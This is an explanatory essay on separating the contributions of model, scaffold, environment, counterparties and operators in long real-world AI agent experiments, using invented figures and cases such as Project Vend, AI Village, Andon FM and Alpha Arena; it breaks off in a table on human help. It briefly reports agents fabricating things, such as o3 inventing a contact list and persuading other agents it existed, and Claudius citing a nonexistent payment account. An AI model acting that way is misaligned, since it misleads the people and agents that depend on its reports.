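# Baselines, ablations and attribution in open-world experiments with AI agents

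## What has to be separated, and what a comparison can show

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as sending an email or placing an order, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats, sometimes for weeks. Developers mostly test agents on benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Since early 2025, some developers, universities and independent groups have also given agents single long jobs in real settings, such as running a shop, raising money for charity or publishing a phone app. If the shop makes a profit, the cause may be the model, the software around it, a run of friendly customers, or a person who stepped in at the right moment. Telling these apart requires a comparison with another run in which one of them was different.

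*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of test an open-world evaluation and offers five criteria for recognising one. The setting is open, with live users, services or platforms instead of a closed copy. The task would take a person days or weeks, and its later steps depend on earlier ones. There is only one task, or a handful, so that evaluators can examine each in detail. People may intervene when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Evaluators mainly read the agent's logs closely, rather than reporting one average score as a benchmark would.

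The criteria are loose, and no single one is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues include a C compiler that agents wrote inside a closed sandbox, because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment at the end. Project Vend fits the criteria better. The AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of real shops, had Anthropic's Claude model run a small office shop for weeks, with real customers, stock and money. The project studied only one business, people monitored it, and the findings mostly describe what the agent did and where it went wrong.

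An open-world experiment is a long task in a real or nearly real setting that an agent attempts once or a few times, and that people judge largely by reading what the agent did. Attempts are few partly because they are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of the compiler at about $20,000 and that of their own first test, in which an agent published an iPhone app, at about $1,000.

### The parts of an outcome

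The model is the trained language model that produces the agent's text and decisions. The scaffold is the software around it: prompts, tools, memory, helper agents, and the rules for retrying and stopping. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines it more briefly as prompts, tools and control logic. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but notes that many terms in the field have no universally accepted definition. The distinction matters little for attribution, so "scaffold" can cover both.

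*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: turning raw feedback into something the model can read, choosing what goes into the model's context, controlling retries and stopping, converting proposals into actions, keeping memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. Any of these can change a result while the model stays the same. For instance, if a scaffold drops old supplier emails from memory, a good model can end up ordering the same stock twice. Some developers also build a native scaffold, one made for their own model, so users often get the model and scaffold together.

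Three more things lie outside the agent. The environment is everything the agent acts on that is not a person, including websites, prices, news, rules and physical stock. Counterparties are the people or other agents it deals with, such as customers, donors or the reviewer who approves an app. The operator is the person or team that sets the agent up and may step in during the run.

Write the outcome as a function of all five:

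*Y*(*m*, *s*, *e*, *c*, *o*)

Here *Y* is whatever the experimenter measures, such as a month's profit, and the letters stand for model, scaffold, environment, counterparties and operator. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. On a benchmark, those two can be nearly all that varies, because every run starts from the same prepared state, but in a shop the environment, counterparties and operator vary too.

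The factors also affect one another. A better model may ask the operator for help less often, and customers who find that an agent gives discounts under pressure will come back and press harder. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe a similar problem in epidemiology, where removing one risk factor for stroke can alter another, as when a change of diet also changes blood pressure. For the shop, *o* should therefore stand for the operator's rule about when to step in. If *o* stood for the number of times the operator stepped in, holding it fixed would leave out part of the better model's effect.

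Researchers have begun to ask for reports that list the sources of an agent's performance. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes a Model, Scaffold and World Reference, which sorts these sources into those three domains, and a reporting template with the headings identity, policy, budget and trace. As a test case, it audits public reports of AI systems solving open problems in mathematics, where a good result may owe much to how the system broke the problem into subgoals and to the proof assistant that checked each step. The reports lacked information that a reader would need to tell the model's contribution from that of the support around it.

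Three domains may be enough for a proof, but in a shop experiment "world" would have to include the prices, the buyers and perhaps the operator, which an experimenter would want to separate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) comes closer. Its reporting list includes the exact model, the scaffold, the environment's starting conditions, whether other people were affected, separate counts of attempted and verified outcomes, the frequency of intervention over repeated trials, and an archive of the agent's actions. With either scheme, a reader could identify the values of *m*, *s*, *e*, *c* and *o* for a run, but would still need a second run for comparison.

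### Why one run is not enough

A single run gives a single value of *Y*. Attribution means comparing values that differ in one argument, for example

*Y*(new model, *s*, *e*, *c*, *o*) − *Y*(old model, *s*, *e*, *c*, *o*)

with everything after the first comma the same in both terms. For any particular shop in any particular month, one of the two terms is missing. The agent that served these customers in June with the new model did not also serve them in June with the old one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every way around it puts some other run in the place of the missing one, and the quality of the answer depends on how good the substitute is.

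Each condition in such a comparison is an arm. A baseline arm shows what would have happened with a human, a simple rule or nothing in the agent's place. Poorly chosen arms can cause confounding, where two or more things change together and their effects can't be told apart. A developer that releases a new model together with a new native scaffold unintentionally creates a confounded comparison. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely answer directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

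Open settings add difficulties that a laboratory can avoid. One is that the environment changes over time. Kapoor and colleagues note that the information available online keeps growing, so a test repeated a year later runs under different conditions. Running the arms at the same time solves that problem but can create interference, in which one arm's treatment changes another arm's outcome. For example, if two agents sell drinks to the same buyers in one building, a price cut by one lowers the other's sales. The formula above then needs another variable for what the other agent is doing.

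### An invented example

Suppose that all these difficulties are gone. The figures that follow are invented. An agent runs a shop for a month under each combination of an old or new model and an old or new scaffold, with the same environment, customers and operator each time and no luck involved. The monthly profits are:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$200 | $0 |
| New model | −$50 | $400 |

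This is a factorial grid, which runs every model under every scaffold. Replacing both the model and the scaffold raises profit by $600, from −$200 to $400. How much of that increase is due to the model?

Upgrading the model first raises profit from −$200 to −$50, so $150 of the gain is attributed to the model and the remaining $450 to the scaffold. Upgrading the scaffold first raises profit to $0, so $200 is attributed to the scaffold and $400 to the model. The model's share of the gain is therefore 25% or 67%, depending on the order, and both calculations use the same four profit figures correctly.

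The two answers differ by $250, and that difference is the interaction: the part of a result that arises because one factor's effect depends on another. It comes straight from the table:

400 − (−50) − 0 + (−200) = 250

The new model is worth $250 more under the new scaffold than under the old one. Perhaps the new model plans purchases well, but only the new scaffold lets it remember the plan. Because the model and scaffold interact, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which is changed first, and there is no single correct way to divide it. The same problem arises in a shop where one assistant orders the stock and another sells it, since no count of the takings would show how much each contributed.

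The reported size of an interaction depends on the convention used to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues measure how far each pairing departs from what the model's average and the scaffold's average together predict. They apply the formula to completion rates, but it also works on profits. For the new pair it predicts $337.50, which is $62.50 less than the actual $400. That difference is a quarter of the $250 interaction because the formula spreads the same interaction over all four cells.

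Averaging over the orders can give a single figure for each component. The model's share is the mean of $150 and $400, which is $275, and the scaffold's is the mean of $450 and $200, which is $325. These are Shapley values, after a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies the rule to an agent's tools, defines a component's Shapley value as its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the components could be added. The rule is attractive because the shares add up to the whole, components that contribute equally get equal shares, and a component that never changes anything gets zero. In a two-by-two table, the model's share can be calculated more quickly by subtracting the average profit with the old model (−$100) from the average with the new one ($175), which again gives $275.

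*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) is, by its own account, the first work to use Shapley values to credit the capabilities of language-model agents. An exact calculation for *n* components needs all 2ⁿ combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Tool use had a value of +0.177 in accuracy, while planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that adding planning to the other components made the agent less accurate on average. Running 32 combinations is practical on a question set but much harder when each run involves operating a shop.

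Even with every cell filled in, the Shapley value is one reasonable convention among several, and it depends on how the experimenter divides up the system. Suppose the new scaffold consists of a memory store and an ordering tool, and neither does anything without the other. The model's average contribution is $275 if the scaffold counts as one component. It falls to about $233 if the memory store and the ordering tool count separately, because there are then three components and six orders in which to add them, even though nothing about the shop has changed. The value also depends on the old model and old scaffold used as the starting point. *MedicalHarness* (2026) notes that in real grids the relative weight of model and scaffold depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks are compared.

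An ablation reruns a system with one component removed or switched off. The losses from ablating each part of the finished system in turn can't be treated as the parts' shares of the gain, because they can add up to more than the whole gain. Going back to the old model costs the shop $400, and going back to the old scaffold costs it $450, which makes $850 of credit for a gain of $600. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses the same problem in public health. An estimate of the global burden of esophageal cancer assigned shares of the deaths to five risk factors, including 39.1% to smoking and 31.8% to alcohol, and the five shares added up to 115.8%. The paper's solution is to count interactions separately. Under its assumptions, the five factors acting separately account for 41.9% of deaths, pairs of factors for another 25.1%, larger combinations for most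 of the remaining overlap, and other causes for 25.4%.

The same bookkeeping for the shop gives $150 to the model alone, $200 to the scaffold alone and $250 to their combination. This seems the most honest of the answers, though it leaves the $250 undivided, which is the part people most want divided. Someone making a decision can usually ask a narrower question that doesn't require knowing the model's share. An owner who has the old scaffold and cannot change it gains $150 from the new model, and an owner who already has the new scaffold gains $400.

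### Different claims, different evidence

Which baselines and ablations an experiment needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. One success, without a control arm, is enough to show that a system can do a task. For example, an agent published an app on Apple's App Store, which shows that this agent can publish an app with that scaffold and that amount of help. A failure would have shown much less, because the next attempt might have worked.

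A single success doesn't show how often an agent will succeed. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts from the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The 98% is the relevant figure for an early warning about what agents may soon do, while a shop owner using the agent would care more about the 42%.

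A claim that one model is better than another needs repeated runs of both. Kapoor and colleagues warn that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. If chance made the invented shop's monthly profit vary with a standard deviation of $300 under the same set-up, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about $424. That is much larger than the $150 that the new model adds under the old scaffold. For a difference of $150 to equal two standard errors, the experimenter would need 32 month-long runs in each arm, or 64 months in total.

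All those months would still show only how the two models perform under one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold can substantially alter which models appear best on some benchmarks. It recommends testing the same models under several scaffolds when the claim is about the models. If the claim is about a product that customers will use without modification, the scaffold is part of what is being tested and can stay the same.

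The hardest claim to support is that a named component caused a result. It requires an arm in which only that component differs, and even then, interactions between components limit what the comparison supports. In the invented shop, removing the new scaffold turns the $400 profit into a $50 loss, while removing the new model instead leaves the shop breaking even. It would be correct to say that the scaffold made the shop profitable, and also correct to say that the model did. Each ablation measures what a component adds when the others are present, but gives little evidence of what it would add in a different setup.

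Keeping everything else the same is also harder than it sounds. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) notes that extra guidance, more computation, constraints on what the agent may do and more chances to fix mistakes can all change success. It says an evaluation of a component should state what support changes, which outcome the component affects and what resources it uses. If a new scaffold also gives the model twice as many tries, the other arm needs the same number. Otherwise, gains from the extra tries will look like gains from the scaffold's design.

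## Deployments compared over time or side by side, without controls

Most public evidence about agents in real businesses comes from two simple kinds of comparison. In one, an organisation runs a project, improves the setup, runs it again and compares the results, usually without keeping the old setup running alongside the new one. In the other, it starts several agents at the same time, with the same money and instructions, and sees which does best, usually with a single run per model.

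### Before and after

Project Vend, in which an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran an office shop, is the best-documented case of the first kind. The shop lost money in spring 2025. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely happened because Claudius needed more scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use.

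By December, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, though the shop still could not reliably make money on even its most popular items. Almost everything about the shop had changed in the meantime:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Instructions | Original shopkeeping prompt | Revised prompts, with a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them |
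| Tools | Web search, email, notes, customer chat, price changes | Also customer records, purchase costs in the inventory, a web browser, forms, payment links and reminders |
| Other agents | None | A "CEO" named Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker named Clothius |
| Environment | One small fridge in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York, one in London, and a laser etching machine |
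| Customers | San Francisco staff, new to the shop | Staff in three cities, some of them tired of haggling |

Even "phase two" is not one setup, since Anthropic kept changing the system throughout and says there was no clean line between the phases.

Anthropic's broadest causal claim is that the changes made the shop more successful. This is probably true of the changes taken together. An agent that starts looking up its costs before quoting prices should make fewer sales at a loss. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so a profitable new machine in London raises the total even if the agent is no better at running a shop. If the average week is profitable, adding machines also makes losing weeks rarer, because one bad sale of cubes matters less against the revenue of four machines than of one.

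Some of the improvement also came from the customers. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The phase-one agent, left in place until autumn, might therefore have lost less money than it did in spring. Without an arm that kept the old setup, there is no way to know how much less. (Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who came to the shop fresh, still talked the agent into giving products away.)

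Anthropic also ranks the checking procedure among the most effective changes. This seems the best supported of its claims about particular changes, because part of the mechanism is visible in the higher quoted prices and longer promised delivery times. But the procedure involved research tools that Anthropic had just improved, and Claudius was also running on a newer model. To isolate the procedure's effect, Anthropic would have had to run the same model and tools without it.

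Anthropic concludes that the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, was not much help and may have been a hindrance. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO also denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but a negative conclusion needs a comparison arm as much as a positive one does. Anthropic also credits better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, so the 80% fall has at least three possible causes: the CEO, the prompts and the tired customers. Refunds could have risen partly because sales did.

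Clothius did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because the two agents had clearly separate roles. Another possibility is that staff wanted company-branded stress balls, the most popular custom product, and would have bought them from any agent that could order them. Giving Claudius the merchandise tools without adding a second agent would help distinguish these explanations. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, but this got much easier after Andon Labs bought the etching machine, which was not a change to the model or the scaffold.

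Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems come from training the models to be helpful. Phase two did not test this, because the models in both phases were trained this way.

The changes were spread over time, and Anthropic's chart marks when the customer-records tool arrived and when each new machine opened, so a reader can look for a jump after each date. This method, called an interrupted time series, works well when there are long, steady records before and after a change, but Project Vend had few steady stretches. Anthropic filled in only two of the four cells in the invented shop's grid, the old model with the old scaffold and the new model with the new scaffold. To test its diagnosis after phase one, that missing scaffolding explained many of the failures, it also needed a third cell, Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools.

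A before-and-after comparison can also make better models look worse. The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, then sets them open-ended goals. The first goal, in 2025, was to raise money for charity. *Season 1 Recap* (Tekofsky) reports that four agents working about two hours a day for 30 days raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The organisers repeated the exercise in 2026 with much more capable models and aimed for a similar number of hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that these agents raised $510, 74% less than the 2025 total.

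Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She says interest fell because the organisers had closed the chat to humans and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. She also notes that the 2026 agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. These explanations are all plausible, and testing each one would require a different comparison.

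The effect of the closed chat would be the easiest to test. The organisers could run two villages at once with the same models, one open to visitors and one closed, or open a single village's chat in randomly chosen weeks. The result is hard to predict, because visitors in 2025 pointed out mistakes, such as an email address that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had made up for a donor, but also asked the agents for games, cat videos and maths lessons in Spanish. The organisers once closed the chat midway through a goal, a 2025 contest to sell merchandise. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* gives a total of about $200 for the contest, without separate figures for before and after the chat closed.

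Visitor counts are enough for a first check of whether a smaller audience explains the fall in donations. If people gave at the same rate as before, a 74% smaller audience would account for the whole fall, and an audience half the size would account for about two-thirds of it. However, agents attract some of their own audience. In 2025 Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of followers on Twitter, while in 2026 GPT-5.4 barely reached 10. Dividing donations by the number of viewers would therefore remove part of the difference between the models, along with the difference between the years.

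The organisers could rerun the fundraiser with the 2025 agents, their old setup and an open chat to see how much circumstances had changed. If those agents also raised about $500, the newer models would probably not be the reason for the lower total. The rerun would not show whether the reason was novelty or audience size. To test the effect of novelty alone, the organisers could send the same appeal to two random halves of a mailing list and tell only one half that agents had run such fundraisers before.

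The agents probably advertised to other agents partly because they had spent the previous week interacting with agents outside the village. Claude Opus, for example, joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Comparing agents that had that week in memory with agents that had a blank memory would show how much the earlier task mattered. If the agents with a blank memory also advertised to other agents, the poor choice of audience would look more like a weakness of the models.

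Tekofsky dismisses the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, pointing out that the newer agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. She is probably right, but her evidence is what the agents produced. The two fundraising totals don't show whether the newer models were better, worse or the same. The 2025 lineup also changed during the month. The organisers replaced GPT-4o on day 12, o1 on day 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on day 23, and only Sonnet 3.7 stayed throughout.

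### Side by side

Starting all the agents at the same time avoids comparing results from different years. Andon Labs did this with Andon FM, in which four models each ran a radio station. Each agent started with the same prompt, $20 and control over its station's music, programming and finances, and had to find its own sponsors.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes stations that ended up with little in common. Claude Haiku 4.5 took up political activism after a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs and eventually tried to quit. Andon Labs considered Gemini 3.1 Pro the best presenter at first, but after 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with ironic songs. It later settled into corporate jargon, using one catchphrase in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days. Grok repeated the same weather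 message every three minutes, also for 84 days. GPT mentioned real political entities an average of 1.3 times a day and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days.

All four stations did badly as businesses. Barrett Media (2026) puts their combined revenue at a few hundred dollars, and Gemini closed the only sponsorship deal, worth $45, with a startup. One deal is far too little evidence to rank the models, because a different model would have had the only sponsor if the startup had chosen another station.

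The models also changed during the experiment, so comparing "Claude" with "Grok" over the whole period means comparing two sequences of models. Claude's station switched from Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to the much larger Opus 4.7 in April, and Grok's moved to Grok 4.3 in May. After Grok's switch, only about 3% of its 5,404 generated messages contained anything to speak aloud, though Andon Labs thought these sounded more human than before.

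Andon Labs partly blames the poor business results on an overly simple scaffold, and it has since moved the stations to the one that its store and café agents use. The side-by-side comparison of stations therefore also includes a before-and-after comparison. Shimabukuro (2026), drawing on a July update from Andon Labs, reports that the agents could by then write software, buy advertisements and email people, but mostly kept to buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners. This is only weak evidence that the simple scaffold was not the main obstacle, because other conditions had also changed. The public launch in May had brought thousands of listeners, some of whom tried to manipulate the presenters, and Andon Labs had added telephone access.

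Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, had much tighter controls. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that pay out on price movements and let a trader bet more money than the account holds. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software sent each model a table of prices and indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes, and the model replied with an order or a decision to hold. All six had the same system prompt and data template, received no news, and traded without human intervention.

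Two models made money and four lost heavily. The published figures disagree about how heavily. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances that Nof1's founder shared, and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview in Chinese, gives percentage returns:

| Model | Return, from ForkLog's balances | Return, from Sina |
|---|---|---|
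| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | −59% | −63% |

Perhaps the two sets value positions that were still open at different moments. Whatever the reason, Gemini and Grok swap places between them.

One would expect a ranking this unstable when the models bet so much of their accounts. A little over two days into the season, Claude's account was up 23%. It held a bitcoin position worth about $68,700 on a balance of about $12,300, so a 1% fall in the price of bitcoin would have cost it 5.6% of the account. Claude finished the season with a loss. Nof1 says that rankings also varied between runs in its tests before the launch, and that it did not intend one season to identify the best trading model.

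The models' trading habits were more stable than their profits. Across the trial runs, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did, and Qwen consistently took the largest positions. Habits are easier to measure than profits because a model makes thousands of decisions in a season but has only one final balance. Since the habits also recurred in separate runs, Nof1 has fairly good evidence that the models behave differently under its prompt. Sina points out that the experiment cannot separate a model's own inclinations from its response to the risk rules in that prompt.

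Nof1 then varied the prompt in Season 1.5, which ran from November 20 to December 3. Eight models traded tokens tied to US technology shares, each with a separate $10,000 account in each of four contests. ForkLog describes the four as a baseline with news and memory, a "Monk Mode" that stressed preserving capital, a "Situational Awareness" mode that showed each model its rivals' results, and a "Max Leverage" mode that required large bets. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and Sina reports that the accounts lost about a third of their money overall.

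Grok 4.20 held four of the six profitable accounts. According to Aigazine, it earned 34.59% with Situational Awareness and 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in the other modes. Seeing its rivals may have improved its trading, but each combination of model and mode had only one account, so the 34.59% could also be due to luck over the fortnight. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in that mode, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Sina notes that Grok's lower number of trades might have been a response to the market rather than to the rankings it was shown.

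The two seasons are even harder to compare. According to Aigazine, Qwen and DeepSeek, first and second in the autumn, had average balances of only about $5,950 soon after Season 1.5 ended. By then the assets, prompts, data and market had changed, and so had some of the competing models. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that uses Season 1.5 data, lists GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro where the first season had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

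Other groups have copied the design. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten agents that began trading in April 2026 with $100,000 each and the same tools and data. The school says it held everything constant except the models' capabilities. Qwen led after six weeks. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticize most trading studies for testing models instead of whole agents and for covering limited periods and assets. Their benchmark is meant to run indefinitely across several markets.

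### Why the same start is not the same treatment

HKU's description is accurate for the first minute, but then the agents' situations begin to diverge. In Alpha Arena, the prompt template stays the same but includes each model's balance and open positions, so models that have made different trades receive different prompts.

If a model's own decisions cause the divergence, it is a legitimate part of that model's effect, but two copies of the same model would diverge too. Pólya's urn, an example from probability, shows how large such differences can be. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. One urn can end up mostly red and an identical one mostly black because of chance in the first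 few draws.

Agents with memory can behave a little like the urn. During the AI Village's merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to treat its own misclicks as further bugs. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit, but the organisers cannot tell because they ran only one copy of each model. Gemini's catchphrase on Andon FM, which grew from 80 to 229 uses a day, may have reinforced itself in a similar way. When early accidents compound like this, more runs are needed to average them out, because extending a single run does not.

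The news is another source of chance variation. The four radio stations broadcast through the same months, but each agent picked its own stories, and those months were only one sample of possible news. Andon Labs calls Claude's choice of cause "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have set off the same activism about something else. If so, the tendency to become an activist comes from the model (or from the model under that prompt), and only the subject of the activism depends on the news. Starting a second Claude station three months later would have tested this directly.

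More runs do not correct the bias from a shared prompt that suits one model better than another. Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order, and so misjudged the market. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing also confused some models. Nof1 fixed both problems, but if it had kept the original order, the contest would have partly measured which models read it correctly. The prompts may have other quirks that nobody has found. Letting each developer tune a prompt for its own model might be fairer, but the results would then reflect both the model and the tuning.

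Sometimes even the starting conditions differ slightly between models. Nof1 set reasoning to the highest level for every model except Qwen3-Max, which won. It also left each model on its default randomness settings, which is reasonable but means the settings were not identical.

Agents that share an environment can also interfere with one another. The four radio stations compete for the same listeners' time, so one can gain listening share only if others lose it. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours of everyone's time. Tekofsky warns that strong models may do better alone than the village suggests. Interference is less of a problem in Alpha Arena because its $10,000 accounts are small relative to the market. The exception is the mode that deliberately showed models their rivals'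 results.

### How many runs a ranking needs

One run of each model is weak evidence about which is better. In the invented shop from the previous section, the new model adds $150 a month under the old scaffold. Suppose again that luck gives monthly profit a standard deviation of $300. If the owner tries each model for one month and picks the one that earns more, that will be the better model only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

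Now suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the $150 difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The standard formula for the number of runs per model is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (300 ÷ 150)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 is how many standard errors apart the two averages must be to count as different at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both averages. With the 32 runs per arm mentioned earlier, an experiment would detect the difference only about half the time.

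Sixty-three runs of each model come to 126 shop-months, or ten and a half years in a single shop. Large differences need far fewer runs because the ratio is squared. A difference of $600 would need about four runs of each model, plus a few more because four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Single runs can therefore still be informative when one agent publishes a working product and another never gets past the login page.

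Trading is noisier than that. The returns of Grok 4.20's four accounts in Season 1.5 had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The accounts used different prompts, which may explain some of the spread. If the spread is all luck, detecting a true gap of 10 points between two models would take about 40 accounts per model. Those accounts would also have to cover different periods, because accounts that all traded in the same fortnight would only show which model suited that fortnight.

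Pooling contests is another way to get more data. Sina cites Flat Circle, which tracks 11 live trading contests and found that the median model made money in only two. This is better evidence about AI traders in general than any single leaderboard. However, the contests cover different markets, and Sina notes that the first season had no bitcoin benchmark.

### When single runs are enough

Kapoor and colleagues would not object to most of this. They argue that open-world evaluations are meant to find the upper bound of what agents can do, given enough resources and help with incidental obstacles, so that institutions get an early warning. They do not offer them as a way to rank agents.

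The defence holds for many successes, including the published iPhone app. Tekofsky makes the same defence of the AI Village, calling it an existence proof and not a controlled experiment. Project Vend's second phase likewise shows that agents with considerable human help can run a small shop through mostly profitable weeks, whatever the reason for the improvement.

"Upper bound" is a slightly misleading name for this, however, because a success gives only a lower bound on the best an agent can do. Poor results do not reveal that limit either. The models in the 2026 fundraiser could have raised more than $510, and a model with a better scaffold could have sold more than the $45 sponsorship.

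The defence also requires an outcome that luck alone is unlikely to produce. An agent can't complete every step of an App Store submission by chance, but a few lucky large bets on volatile assets can earn it 22% in 17 days. The best return also tends to rise with the number of accounts. If 32 equally skilled traders had independent, normally distributed returns, the best of them would typically finish about two standard deviations above the average. A winning account in Alpha Arena is therefore poor evidence of trading ability, even as an existence proof.

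The defence does not cover the explanations that organisers add afterwards. When Anthropic says that procedures worked and the CEO did not, or Andon Labs blames the scaffold, they are explaining why an agent did something, rather than showing what it can do. Those claims need comparisons, however good the reasons for running only one shop. The defence does not cover public leaderboards either. Nof1 is candid about its caveats, but readers who see six models ranked by profit will tend to take the ranking as the finding.

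### Cheap improvements

Organisers could learn much more from these projects without paying for 126 months of shopkeeping. The simplest step is to change one thing at a time and wait long enough to see the result. Anthropic could have installed Sonnet 4.0 with the old tools, waited a month, and then added the customer records. This would have allowed separate before-and-after comparisons for the model and the tools, though it would not have removed the effect of customers losing interest.

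Keeping the old version running at one site also helps account for changes in customer behavior. Suppose two machines each lose $200 a month, and the owner upgrades the agent at only one of them. The upgraded machine then makes $100 a month, while the other machine's monthly loss shrinks to $80 because customers have stopped haggling. In a before-and-after comparison, the upgrade appears to add $300 a month. Subtracting the $120 improvement at the machine with the old agent leaves $180. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the upgrade, both machines would have improved by the same amount.

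Project Vend had four machines by the end, so Anthropic could have tried this. Two machines in San Francisco would have similar customers, but those customers could walk from one to the other for a discount. London and New York are far enough apart to prevent that, but their staff may differ. Swapping the two versions between sites halfway through would help correct for this difference. If shared events, such as a holiday or a company party, also make the two sites' profits rise and fall together, the comparison needs fewer runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between the sites' profits, it needs about 32 pairs of runs instead of 63 runs per model.

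Some components are easy to switch on and off. Anthropic could have randomly chosen each week whether to run the CEO agent, then compared discounts, refunds and profits between the weeks with and without it. The weeks would not be fully independent, because customers would remember the previous week's refusals, but ten or twenty of them would be better evidence than a single comparison of before and after the agent was introduced.

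Organisers can spend money they have already committed on repeated runs. In Season 1.5, $320,000 funded one account for each of eight models in each of four modes. The same sum could have given each model four identical accounts under one prompt, and the spread among them would have shown how much a model's results vary when its setup stays the same. Nof1 could also split each $10,000 stake into several smaller ones, though this would require more calls to the models. For its second season, which had not started by late November 2026, Nof1 plans a longer contest with more comparison arms, including simple strategies such as buying and holding.

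## How much of the result came from people

Even a well-planned comparison of two agents can mislead if people helped one of them more than the other. People can affect an agent's results in three ways. Operators may fix problems during the run. The people it deals with, such as customers and reviewers, may be cooperative or difficult. And someone may be secretly directing an agent that seems to act alone.

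### Help during a run

CRUX #1, in which an agent published an iPhone app, has one of the more careful public accounts of operator help. Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, the accounts it needed and an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

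People stepped in five times. Three of these interventions concerned Apple's requirements, such as a two-factor login check that Apple stops software from approving. Another was to restart OpenClaw after it crashed. The fifth came when the agent asked for help because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent only for this one, so their main finding is that it needed one avoidable intervention. Other counts are also defensible:

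| What counts as human help | Number |
|---|---|
| Every time a person stepped in | 5 |
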